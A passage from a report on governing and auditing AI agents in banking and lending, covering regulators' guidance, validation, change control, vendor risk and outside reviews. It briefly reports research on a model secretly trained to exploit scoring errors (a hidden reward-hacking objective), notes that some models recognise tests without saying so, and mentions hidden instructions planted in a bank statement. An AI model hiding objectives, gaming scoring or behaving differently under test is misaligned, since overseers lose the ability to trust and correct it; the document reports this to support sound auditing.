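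Alexander's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (May 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB considered retaining overall accountability more important than keeping a human in the loop. The FSB's draft, published three weeks later, favours setting limits on agents in advance over reviewing each of their decisions, and expects firms to need AI systems that monitor other AI systems, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. The draft also recommends human approval for large payments, and the final text in October is firmer about oversight of higher-risk uses.

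These positions conflict less than the headlines suggest. The FSB's "more oversight" includes limits, monitoring and appeals as well as approvals, so a bank could follow the October text without adding an approval screen. The May remarks are about who answers for the result, and a bank can hold a senior manager responsible whether or not an officer approves each loan. Regulators fined Citigroup, for example, for its screens and limits, although one trader had made the mistake.

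*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues for more human involvement. It contends that people have to supervise agents while they work, because no firm can test every sequence of actions in advance and checking only the final output misses errors. The paper accepts that such supervision has become harder as agents have improved. Green could agree with this and still object to a firm that relies on supervision it has never tested.

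The FSB draft and Green disagree about how far a firm may rely on an untested human checkpoint. The FSB draft accepts closer human review as partial compensation for a model that is hard to explain, while Green would first require evidence that the review works. Suppose the invented lender picks an agent that misreads 2% of files over a more expensive one that misreads 1%, because officers review the large loans. On 200 files a day, the cheaper agent makes four errors and the better one makes two. If the officers catch only 13.6% of the cheaper agent's errors, the rate in Anthropic's experiment, about 3.5 a day get through, compared with two from the better agent with no review.

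Green wrote about governments, whose decisions people often can't avoid by going elsewhere, but his demand for evidence also suits lenders well because testing officers with planted errors costs little. A weak checkpoint can still be worth keeping, since even inattentive officers stop some bad payments and the delay gives other controls time to act. But until a lender has tested its officers, it should choose its agent and set its loss limits as if the officers would catch nothing.

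## How firms divide responsibility for checking agents

Someone at the invented lender has to plant the test errors, set the loss limits and tighten those limits when the officers do badly on the test. The head of lending would have a conflict of interest in doing all three, because that person also has a target for new loans. Banks usually handle this conflict by splitting the work among three *lines of defence*. The first line is the department that runs the agent, in this case lending. The second is the risk and compliance staff, who set standards for the first line and challenge its decisions. The third is internal audit, which examines the other two and reports to the board.

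| | Logs | Alerts | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending department | Reads runs to answer complaints and fix faults | Investigates each alert and stops the agent if necessary | Approves loans above $25,000 |
| Risk and compliance | Samples runs for problems the department hasn't reported | Sets the thresholds and reviews how staff closed alerts | Plants errors and decides whether to change the $25,000 limit |
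| Internal audit | Compares logged payments with bank statements | Picks old alerts and finds out whether anyone acted on them | Checks that the planted errors were a fair test |

When the bakery stops paying, the lending department corrects the file and tries to recover the money. Risk staff search the log for other borrowers whose internal transfers the agent counted as income, because the same fault may have affected hundreds of loans. Internal audit asks why nobody tested the agent for this fault before it went live.

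The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written for statistical models rather than agents, uses the term "effective challenge" for criticism that leads to changes. The critics need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to get changes made. People with both expertise and independence are hard to find for this work, because most of those who understand an agent's prompts and tool permissions are building it. A simple test of standing is whether risk staff can cut off an agent's access to payments without the head of lending's consent.

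Having three lines of defence doesn't guarantee three useful checks. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in *Changing banking for good* (2013) that the system had promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that responsibilities were blurred and that risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the front line. When firms use an agent, all three lines may also rely on the same log, in which case all three would miss anything the log left out.

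A small lender may have two risk staff and no audit department. Under the Federal Reserve guidance, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the firm is organised. Such a lender could pay an outside firm to test the agent, as long as someone on its own staff can understand the results.

### From inventory to retirement

Risk staff can't challenge an agent they don't know about, so the process starts with an inventory. In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued its examiners a framework on banks' use of AI. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists what a bank may record about each agent. The loan agent's entry might look like this.

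| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Decides small-business loan applications and pays out approved loans |
| Forbidden uses | Personal loans; changes to a borrower's account number |
| Who or what may start it | The application system only |
| Access | Applicants' documents, credit bureau, scoring model, payment system |
| Human review | Loans above $25,000 |
| Suspension | Any unexplained jump in payments |
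| Owner | Head of small-business lending |
| Fallback | Loan officers decide by hand |

The next step is to rate the agent's risk. The OCC (2026) suggests basing the rating on the consequences of failure, the authority the bank has given the agent and the degree of human oversight, rather than on how advanced the technology is. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. The loan agent would get a high rating because the lender can rarely recover the money it pays out.

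A high rating calls for more validation, meaning tests by people who didn't build the agent. Testing the parts separately isn't enough. Aldridge and Krawciw warn that every component can behave exactly as specified and the combination can still fail. With the bakery's loan, for example, the document agent might have been instructed to add up all deposits, while the scoring model was designed to take monthly revenue. Each could work correctly and pass its own test, but together they would treat transfers between the bakery's accounts as sales. A validator would find the fault by running whole applications with known answers through the complete system.

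Validators should also question what an agent is trying to achieve. For an agent that blocks fraudulent payments, Aldridge and Krawciw propose that the firm write down the cost of missing a fraud (c_FN) and the cost of blocking an honest payment (c_FP). People outside the team responsible for the agent's accuracy should approve both numbers. If a payment has probability p of being fraudulent, approving it costs p × c_FN on average and blocking it costs (1 − p) × c_FP. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

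p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a missed fraud costs $500 and the team puts the cost of a wrongly blocked payment at $5, the agent should block any payment with more than about a 1% chance of fraud, even though 99 out of 100 payments at that threshold are honest. If the team raises the $5 figure to $50, the threshold rises to about 9%. Fraud losses appear in the accounts, but the cost of annoying honest customers mostly doesn't, so a team that sets both figures itself is likely to choose a low cost for wrongly blocked payments.

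Permission to use an agent should come with limits on amounts, volumes and time. A lender might let the agent pay out up to 50 loans a day, each below $10,000, and have officers check every one. If they find no serious errors in the first 1,000 loans, the lender can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 0.3%, using the common rule of thumb of dividing 3 by the number of cases. At a full volume of 2,000 loans a day, that could still mean about six serious errors a day. The estimate also assumes that the officers would have noticed any serious errors and that larger loans are no harder to assess.

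Once the agent is running, its owner handles alerts, and risk staff review the alerts and override rates. After a serious failure, someone other than the owner should lead the review, because the owner may have approved the change that caused the failure.

Some incidents also start legal deadlines. In the United States, according to Aldridge and Krawciw, a bank typically has ten business days to reach a preliminary view on a consumer's disputed electronic transfer, and 45 days to resolve it. A bank that detects signs of a crime has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. It must not tell the suspect about the report. If an applicant hid instructions in a bank statement, the lender would therefore need to restrict access to its incident file. An agent that writes to customers shouldn't be able to read it.

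Firms need a separate checklist for retiring an agent. Knight Capital's losses came from an old function it had stopped using but never removed. When the invented lender retires its agent, it should revoke the agent's credentials, remove the code, finish or reassign open applications, and keep the logs for as long as the loans they cover could be disputed.

### When an agent needs new permission

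Permission covers the agent that the validators tested, and that agent can change within weeks.

| Change | Why it matters | What to do before the agent resumes |
|---|---|---|
| New model release | Individual decisions may change even if average accuracy doesn't | Repeat the full tests and grant new permission |
| Edited prompt | The model may lose information it needs | Repeat the full tests if the edit affects decisions, or a short automatic test if it only fixes spelling |
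| New tool | The agent can do something that nobody has assessed | Redo the risk rating, tests and permission |
| Higher payment limit | The same mistake costs more and fewer files reach an officer | Reconsider the permission and loss limits |
| Extra agent in the chain | The system may reach different decisions | Repeat the full tests |
| New type of borrower | The old test cases no longer represent the applicants | Write new test cases and grant new permission |

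Changes that look minor can matter a lot, as Arslan found after deleting one sentence from a prompt and Han found after adding agents to a chain.

The OCC's framework refers to reassessment after a "material" change, and the lending department has an incentive to call its changes immaterial. The lender can take that decision away from the department by storing a fingerprint of the approved prompt, model version, tools and limits. If the running agent's fingerprint doesn't match, the payment system rejects its instructions until risk staff have classified the change. Firms usually rely on a written policy instead, which Aldridge and Krawciw call the "compliance-as-PDF problem" because a policy can't stop an agent whose behaviour has changed.

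Under older practice, firms reviewed models on a fixed schedule. American guidance from 2011 told banks to review each model at least once a year, which suited models that did not change between reviews. But the model releases that Han compared came out about two months apart. With annual reviews, a harmful change made on a random day would go unreviewed for six months on average, during which the hypothetical lender's agent would handle about 250,000 more applications.

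The lender needs scheduled reviews as well as reviews after each change, because some problems don't come from any single change. The mix of applicants may shift slowly, fraudsters may learn the $25,000 limit, or a dozen small edits may together change how the agent behaves. The lender could make each permission expire after a year, so that the agent stops if staff forget a review.

### Agents bought from vendors

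A lender that buys its agent may not know when the agent changes. Aldridge and Krawciw describe a hypothetical hedge fund that bases its trades on a model licensed from a vendor. The vendor upgrades the model and the fund's returns shift, but no alert is triggered because the data feed, the model and the software that picks the trades all work as intended.

The contract should therefore require advance notice of changes, access to the logs and a right to test. The lender should also run its own test, because it depends on the vendor for notice. Each night it could send the agent 200 old applications with payments switched off, and compare the decisions with the agent's usual ones. If the agent departs from its usual decision 5% of the time, as Khatchadourian's agents did, about ten decisions will differ on an ordinary night. A release that changed 3 decisions in 32, as one release in Han's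 study did, would raise this to about 28. A release that changed only 1% of decisions would add about two, too few to distinguish from chance.

The firm remains responsible even for what it can't inspect. In one of Aldridge and Krawciw's case studies, a tribunal held Air Canada liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The Federal Reserve guidance acknowledges that banks might not receive a vendor's code, data or methods, but it still advises them to understand the model's design and keep checking its results. The guidance no longer explicitly requires a contingency plan in case the vendor fails, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). A lender whose agent decides 2,000 applications a day should still have one.

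Checking vendors one bank at a time is also wasteful, since fifty banks may ask the same company the same questions. Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026) reports that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another US bank regulator, wants an independent body to help certify that vendors meet federal guidelines. *Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization* (2026) proposes that certification cover the reusable parts of a review and leave judgements about a particular institution to each bank. For example, a certificate could confirm that a vendor protects its data, but each bank would still have to check whether the vendor's agent understands bakeries' bank statements.

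In September 2026, US regulators proposed new guidance on managing risk from vendors and other third parties (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). They extended the comment period in November.

### The American guidance that leaves agents out

The April guidance (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC) replaced the 2011 guidance. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, it dropped the annual review, the board's duty to approve policies each year and the suggestion that banks tie validators' pay to the quality of their work. The new guidance applies mainly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The invented lender makes perhaps $5 billion of loans a year, so it would probably have less than that even if it were a bank.

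The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and also excludes simple fixed rules. In the bakery's case, it would cover the scoring model but not the $25,000 rule, the loan agent that chose the terms or the document agent that produced the wrong revenue figure.

Agents are still subject to supervision. Under the guidance, banks should use their general risk management to choose controls for anything it doesn't cover. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices that result from poor control of models.

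In April, the OCC promised in *Model Risk Management* (2026) to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". The request was still only planned on 9 July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and there was no public sign of it by early December.

The November framework partly fills the gap. The OCC announced it in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a notice named after the US government's new term for AI. The framework groups sixteen components under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance, and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. Morrison Foerster notes that it sets out what examiners should consider but creates no new requirements for banks.

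In February, the Treasury published the most detailed American list of controls. Its Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework adapts a general framework by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It includes a questionnaire on a firm's stage of AI adoption, a matrix of risks and controls, a guidebook and a reference guide, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026). The matrix sorts 230 control objectives by stage of adoption, so that a firm can add controls as it uses more AI, according to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*. The objectives cover governance, data, validation, monitoring, vendors and consumer protection, among other areas.

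More than 100 financial institutions helped develop the framework, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*. Their involvement should make it practical, though firms rarely write demanding standards for themselves. The framework isn't binding, but in *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026), ZwillGen expects it to influence examinations, internal audits and contracts with vendors.

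A long list can also encourage firms to count controls instead of testing them. A lender could meet an objective such as "a person approves large payments" even if its officers catch almost no errors. Risk staff should record a measured result for each important objective, such as the share of planted errors that officers caught.

### Singapore and the United Kingdom

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that apply to all financial institutions and all types of AI, including agents, and plans to add details later. Firms are to assign clear accountability, manage risks throughout an AI system's life and match their controls to the risk (Xinhua, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*, 2026). They are also accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide (CNA, *Financial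 institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026).

The AI risk management guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) do not apply yet. The expectations on oversight and risk management systems start on 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls start a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. MAS will also consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance is needed for agents, according to Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026). Firms that want to start sooner can use a handbook and case studies that MAS developed with 24 industry partners, described in MLex's *Singapore rolls out AI risk management toolkit for financial institutions* (2026).

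The United Kingdom focuses on who is accountable for a failure. Its senior managers regime grew out of the same parliamentary commission that criticised the three lines of defence. The regime started with banks in 2016 and covered most other financial firms by the end of 2019. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager personally for not taking the steps reasonably expected of someone in that job.

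Managers who relied on a supplier can face these penalties. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed its outsourcing properly before a 2018 computer migration that locked many customers out of their accounts.

It is less clear what counts as a reasonable step with an AI agent. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers need about their firms' AI. The head of lending's obvious evidence of reasonable steps would be the inventory entry, the validation results and the record of each permission. Personal liability gives managers a reason to insist on these records that the non-binding guidance for American banks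 doesn't give them. But liability can also encourage managers to collect paperwork that protects them without improving the agent.

### How many firms have a system for this

Aldridge and Krawciw report that 88% of finance professionals in a May 2026 poll had no operational governance framework for agents, though all were aware of agents in their institution or industry. The poll was an informal one on LinkedIn, open to anyone interested, and the paper doesn't give the number of responses. Aldridge and Krawciw think the true share without a framework is probably higher, because people who follow AI closely were more likely to respond. But the true share could also be lower, because people frustrated by weak controls have more reason to answer a poll about them. Some respondents may also not have known what their risk department does.

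Their second figure is more reliable. It comes from public filings by 100 of the largest US money managers. Of the 75 that disclosed some use of AI, 24 (32%) also disclosed a formal governance policy. But a firm can have a policy without mentioning it in a filing, and the figure covers AI of every kind, not only agents. It also excludes smaller managers and banks.

In the Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's 2024 survey of 118 firms, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, 84% said they had a person accountable for their AI framework. Most also divided accountability among three or more people or bodies. The firms were answering their own regulators, so they had a reason to look organised, and few used agents at the time.

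The American and British results can both be right, because naming an accountable person is much easier than building an inventory of agents, testing every change and stopping agents that fail. Researchers could learn more by surveying firms on how many agents are in their inventory and when they last refused or withdrew permission for one.

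## What outside reviewers examine and what they can establish

Firms described their own controls in all of those surveys and filings. An outside reviewer can compare those descriptions with what the firm does. The value of this comparison depends on who hired the reviewer, which records the reviewer may see and what consequences a bad result has for the firm.

| Review | Who chooses and pays | What the reviewer examines | What follows from a bad result |
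|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory examination | The supervisor chooses, and banks often pay through fees | Any record the supervisor can legally demand | Private criticism, fines or limits on business |
| Financial-statement audit | The firm, usually through its board's audit committee | Whether the accounts contain large errors | A qualified opinion, which can alarm investors |
| SOC 2 report | The firm or vendor under review | Controls over security and up to four other areas | A list of failures that customers can read |
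| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | The firm | How the firm manages its AI | No certificate |
| Technical testing | Usually the firm or its vendor | How a model or agent behaves in chosen tests | Whatever the contract provides |
| EU AI Act assessment of credit scoring | The provider, which assesses itself | Its own documents and development process | Correction, withdrawal or a fine, if an authority later finds a breach |

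Auditors of financial statements look for errors big enough to mislead investors, and a common rule of thumb sets that threshold at 5% of profit before tax. If the invented lender earns $100 million, it would take about a hundred errors the size of the bakery's $48,000 to reach it. Auditors also estimate how many borrowers will repay, which might eventually reveal a widespread fault in the revenue figures.

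SOC 2 is a report format from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, and vendors use it to reassure customers. A type 1 report covers the design of controls on one date, while a type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Security is the only category the report must cover. The vendor decides whether to add "processing integrity", the category most relevant to whether an agent handles figures correctly. The report also lists controls that the vendor expects its customers to operate, such as removing access for staff who leave.

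ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 standard for managing AI in an organisation. A certifier checks that the firm assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems, then returns each year while the three-year certificate is valid. The certificate is decent evidence that somebody at the lender is responsible for the loan agent, but almost no evidence of how often the agent makes errors.

The EU's AI Act doesn't require an outside assessor for credit scoring systems. Under Article 43, the provider checks its own quality management, technical documentation and development process. Among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can require an outside body. A lender that builds its own scoring model counts as the provider and so assesses its own model, although its financial supervisor can inspect the documents later. The self-assessment isn't due until December 2027.

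Of the outside reviewers, supervisors have the widest access and can impose the strongest penalties. The OCC's handbook on large banks provides for verification procedures as well as ordinary supervision, so examiners can test whether records are reliable. But American examination reports are confidential, so customers and investors rarely learn the result. The hypothetical lender isn't a bank, so the OCC wouldn't normally examine it.

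### One review of the loan agent

Suppose the lender's board hires an outside firm to review the agent fourteen months after the bakery's loan. At every step, the reviewers depend on records the lender made earlier.

| Step | Records it depends on | If they are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Inventory of agents, list of payment credentials | Reviewers overlook an agent |
| Access | Contracts with vendors, list of where data are kept | Reviewers learn too late that a vendor won't share its records |
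| Sampling | Bank statements, full list of applications | Unlogged payments can't enter the sample |
| Tracing | Audit log, register of who may approve what | An approval looks valid when it isn't |
| Retesting | Earlier test files and results, a copy of the system | Reviewers have to take the lender's test results on trust |
| Findings | The lending policy in force at the time | Nobody can tell whether an action broke a rule |
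| Follow-up | Dates and contents of changes | Old and new behaviour get mixed together |

The reviewers begin by choosing questions they can answer, such as whether every payment above $25,000 last year had a valid approval for that amount and account. Whether the agent is "safe" is too vague. They also compare the agents in the inventory with the programs that hold payment credentials, to find any agents that nobody registered.

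The reviewers then ask for the log, the applicants' documents and a test copy of the agent. The bank should send its statements directly to them so that nobody at the lender can edit them. If the lender refuses to provide a record, the report has to include the refusal and the conclusions the reviewers cannot draw as a result.

The reviewers choose the sample files using their own random numbers. They draw payments from the bank statements and refusals from the application system. This is harder than drawing both from the agent's log, but it lets them select payments that are missing from the log.

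The reviewers' sample includes the bakery's $48,000 loan. They start with the transfer on the bank statement and work backwards. The payment number leads to the agent's instruction, the instruction cites the loan officer's approval, and the fingerprint in the approval matches the amount and the account. The reviewers also need to check that the officer had the authority to approve the loan. A register should show that on that day she could approve loans of this size, that the head of lending had given her this power, and that the board had allowed the head of lending to do so. If she had moved to another department a week earlier, the approval would be invalid even if the log looked perfect.

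From all this, reviewers can establish that the payment was authorised, but not that the loan was sensible. To find the true revenue of $15,700, they have to open the twelve bank statements and add up the customers' deposits themselves.

Next, the reviewers retest the controls on a copy of the system. They try to pay $26,000 without approval, use one approval twice and change the account after an officer has approved the loan. They also repeat some of the lender's planted-error tests with their own files, since officers may have learned to recognise the old ones.

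If reviewers find that the agent counted internal transfers as revenue in 3 of 60 sampled applications, the error rate in the sample is 5%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7% to 13.7%, or roughly 12,500 to 100,000 applications a year. A useful finding includes this range, the cause (the document agent adds up all deposits) and the policy the error breaks. A vaguer finding, such as "weaknesses in document processing", would be easier for the head of lending to accept but also to ignore.

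The lender could change the document agent's instructions in a day, but it also has to search its past approvals, because the change doesn't help borrowers who already have loans they can't afford. For the follow-up, the reviewers need a new sample of runs made after the change. To be 95% confident that the fault now affects less than 1% of applications, they need to check 299 runs and find the fault in none of them.

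### What sixty clean runs prove

Finding nothing wrong in 60 runs sounds reassuring, and auditors often test controls with samples of about that size. To see what it proves, ask how high the true fault rate could be before a clean sample became very unlikely. If a share p of all runs is faulty, the chance that n random runs are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

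p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 60, p is about 4.9%. The lender handles 730,000 applications a year, so some 35,000 of them could be faulty.

| Sampled runs, all sound | Fault rate could still be | Faulty runs a year |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 35,600 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 7,300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2,200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 730 |

At half an hour per run, 60 runs take 30 hours of work and 3,000 runs take 1,500 hours, which is most of a working year for one person.

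The same formula gives the chance of missing a known problem. If 4 of each day's 2,000 runs are faulty, as assumed earlier for the anomaly detector, the year has 1,460 faulty runs, and a sample of 60 has an 89% chance of containing none of them.

The table's figures are also too favourable, because they assume that reviewers recognise every fault they see. The lender's officers caught only four in ten planted errors of the same type as the bakery's. If outside reviewers did no better and noticed nothing in 60 runs, the fault rate could still be about 12%.

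Random sampling is especially likely to miss faults that cluster. If a faulty model release ruined every decision on a single day before the lender withdrew it, it would affect 2,000 applicants, but the sample would have only a 15% chance of including any of them. The reviewers should therefore add runs from the days after each change of model, prompt or tool. They need the lender's change records to identify these runs, and they have to report them separately, because runs chosen for being risky can't be used to estimate the rate for the whole year.

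### Checking every run

Reviewers can answer some questions without sampling, because a program can read all of the about 29 million entries added to the log each year. It can check that each payment above $25,000 has an earlier approval, that the amounts and accounts match, that no approval appears twice, and that the approver was on the register that day. If the log is complete and accurate, these checks cover all 730,000 runs and would find even a single unapproved payment above $25,000.

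But the program can be wrong. If it reads amounts in cents as dollars, or skips entries in an older format, it may report no exceptions even when the log contains violations. The reviewers should add a few dozen known violations to a copy of the log and confirm that the program finds them all.

Like any set of fixed rules, the program would also miss the bakery's doubled revenue, because the $31,400 figure stays the same from the document agent's reply to the scoring model. The reviewers could have a second program recalculate revenue from all the bank statements, but it would make its own mistakes, and people would have to settle the disagreements. If the two figures differed in 1% of runs, people would have 7,300 files to settle. A sensible review uses programs to check the rules and has people read a sample of the disagreements. They also read a sample of the runs that looked fine, because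 otherwise nobody would find the errors that both programs miss.

### What a tester can't see from outside

Technical testers can often only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that this isn't enough, because testers who can examine the model's weights and internal activity can search for harmful inputs more efficiently and investigate why a failure happened. Casper and colleagues also wanted testers to have access to materials such as the model's training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

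An experiment at Anthropic the following year supports them. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, secretly trained a model to exploit known errors in the systems that score models' answers. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded within three days. The fourth could only send the model questions, and failed. The test was small, and the hidden objective had left obvious traces in the training data, which a real fault might not. Outside testers also have to allow for models that, like Claude Opus 4.6, can recognise a test without writing that they have done so.

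A lender that rents its model has no access to the weights, so its reviewers won't see them either. It can give them everything else, which may well matter more for the loan agent. Reviewers who could only submit applications might send 500 without including one from a bakery with two bank accounts. If they could read the document agent's instructions and saw "add up all deposits", they could spot the problem in a minute.

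Lenders worry that reviewers will leak customers' data or lending criteria. Casper and colleagues suggest reducing this risk with legal agreements and secure facilities. For example, reviewers could work on the lender's computers and take away only their notes.

### When the firm picks and pays its reviewer

A reviewer who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher.

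For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less. Because the changes were combined, the experiment can't show which had the largest effect.

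Judging an AI loan agent is harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, so a reviewer can more easily hide leniency. Bad reviews are also harder to expose because nobody can easily repeat them. British regulators already have a partial remedy. They can require a financial firm to pay for a report by a "skilled person". The regulator can choose that person and decides whether the work was good enough.

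### New York's compulsory hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's ratio is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it does not stop an employer from using a tool after publishing a very poor result.

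For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for job applicants. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer that expects an audit to show a bad ratio can conclude that a recruiter makes the decision and that the law therefore doesn't apply.

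The city's enforcement was also weak. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), New York's state comptroller reported that the responsible city department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

A law on lending agents could fail in the same way. If it covered only agents that "decide", a lender could argue that its officers decide on large loans and its written policy decides on the rest. A rule based on facts that outsiders can check, such as whether the software holds payment credentials, would be harder to avoid. The law would also need to state what happens after a bad result.

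### What supervisors asked in 2026

By June, US bank examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to Quartz (2026). In May, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had asked whether supervisory guidance was still "fit for the future".

By October, the questions had become more specific. Citing unnamed sources, Anand, Seers and Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three US regulators were asking whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, used agents in cyber defence and could control increasingly autonomous systems. They also report that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank (ECB) were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. In July, Pape (2026) reported in *ECB tells banks* that the ECB had given banks until 31 October to fix weaknesses in their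 defences against AI-related cyber threats. The order also covered the European units of four large American banks.

These questions concern attacks and outages more than bad loans. A bank that answers them well may be able to shut down its agent within a minute and still not know how often the agent misreads revenue. A bank's statement that it can control its agents also isn't a test of whether it can. The OCC's November framework comes closer to such a test. Under "assurance", meaning evidence that controls continue to work, it lists testing, auditability and internal audit. The framework isn't binding, but banks typically follow such guidance closely, according to *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026).

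Smaller banks will face similar questions. According to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners. CIMCON, a software vendor with a commercial interest in banks being worried, writes in *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* (2026) that examiners already ask every bank, regardless of size, how it governs AI that the April guidance leaves out.

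It is less clear what American examiners can do about a poor answer, because an OCC rule stops them from formally criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap newer policies that set a higher threshold for criticism, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks. Even if an examiner found that loan officers missed most planted errors, the bank might face no formal consequence if it had lost little money so far.

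### Live testing, Project Noor and the accord's auditors

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs a programme called AI Live Testing, in which it works with firms while they introduce AI. It planned two groups of about five to ten firms each (FCA (2025)). The firms receive guidance from the FCA and from Advai, a company that specialises in testing AI and provides independent technical evidence. The first group included NatWest, Monzo, Santander and the lender Gain Credit, and concentrated on retail uses such as debt resolution and financial advice (Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms*).

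The second group started in April 2026. Its eight members include Barclays, Experian, GoCardless and UBS, according to FX News Group's *Barclays, Experian, Lloyds, and UBS chosen by FCA to live test AI* (2026). The group is testing payments by agents, credit score insights and detection of money laundering (Financial Reporter's *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing*). These are close to the uses this report covers, so the results should be valuable. The FCA (2026) plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027.

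The firms in the live testing had applied to take part, and firms with badly controlled agents had little reason to apply. The evaluation could therefore show which tests are practical and which problems turn up in careful firms, but not how common those problems are elsewhere. Live testing gives the regulator an early look at a system, but a firm's participation doesn't certify that system.

Project Noor, from the Bank for International Settlements, aims to give supervisors their own tools for examining firms' AI models. The project description outlines a planned prototype that combines explanation methods with tests of fairness and robustness, but it gives no results. If the prototype works, a supervisor could compute an explanation of the bakery's credit score without accepting the lender's choice of method and reference group. The explanation methods would still have their known weaknesses,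 and they suit scoring models much better than agents.

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. These auditors will examine the AI companies rather than the financial firms that use their systems. The agreement implements a voluntary accord that the companies signed with the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the hiring deadline, so the auditors may start work before the standards are set.

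Such an auditor could be useful to a bank that rents a model from one of these companies, because it might see training records and internal tests that the bank can't. But it won't examine the bank's own prompts, tool permissions, approval limits or officers. Even if the model behind the loan agent received a clean report, the doubled revenue, the wrong approver and a second payment to the bakery could still occur. The accord also doesn't help a lender that runs an open model from another developer. And if the companies choose and pay their auditors in the ordinary way, the auditors will have the same conflict of interest that distorted the reports in Gujarat. A bank should ask its provider what the auditor examined and found before relying on the audit.

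### Whether two kinds of reviewer are better than one

Combining inside and outside review helps because each makes up for a weakness in the other. Internal auditors know the lender's systems, can look at runs every week and hear about problems informally from colleagues. Outside reviewers visit for a few weeks and may not know which questions to ask, but their careers don't depend on the head of lending, so they can more easily recommend stopping the agent. A supervisor can also see patterns across firms, such as one fraudster sending the same doctored bank statements to ten lenders.

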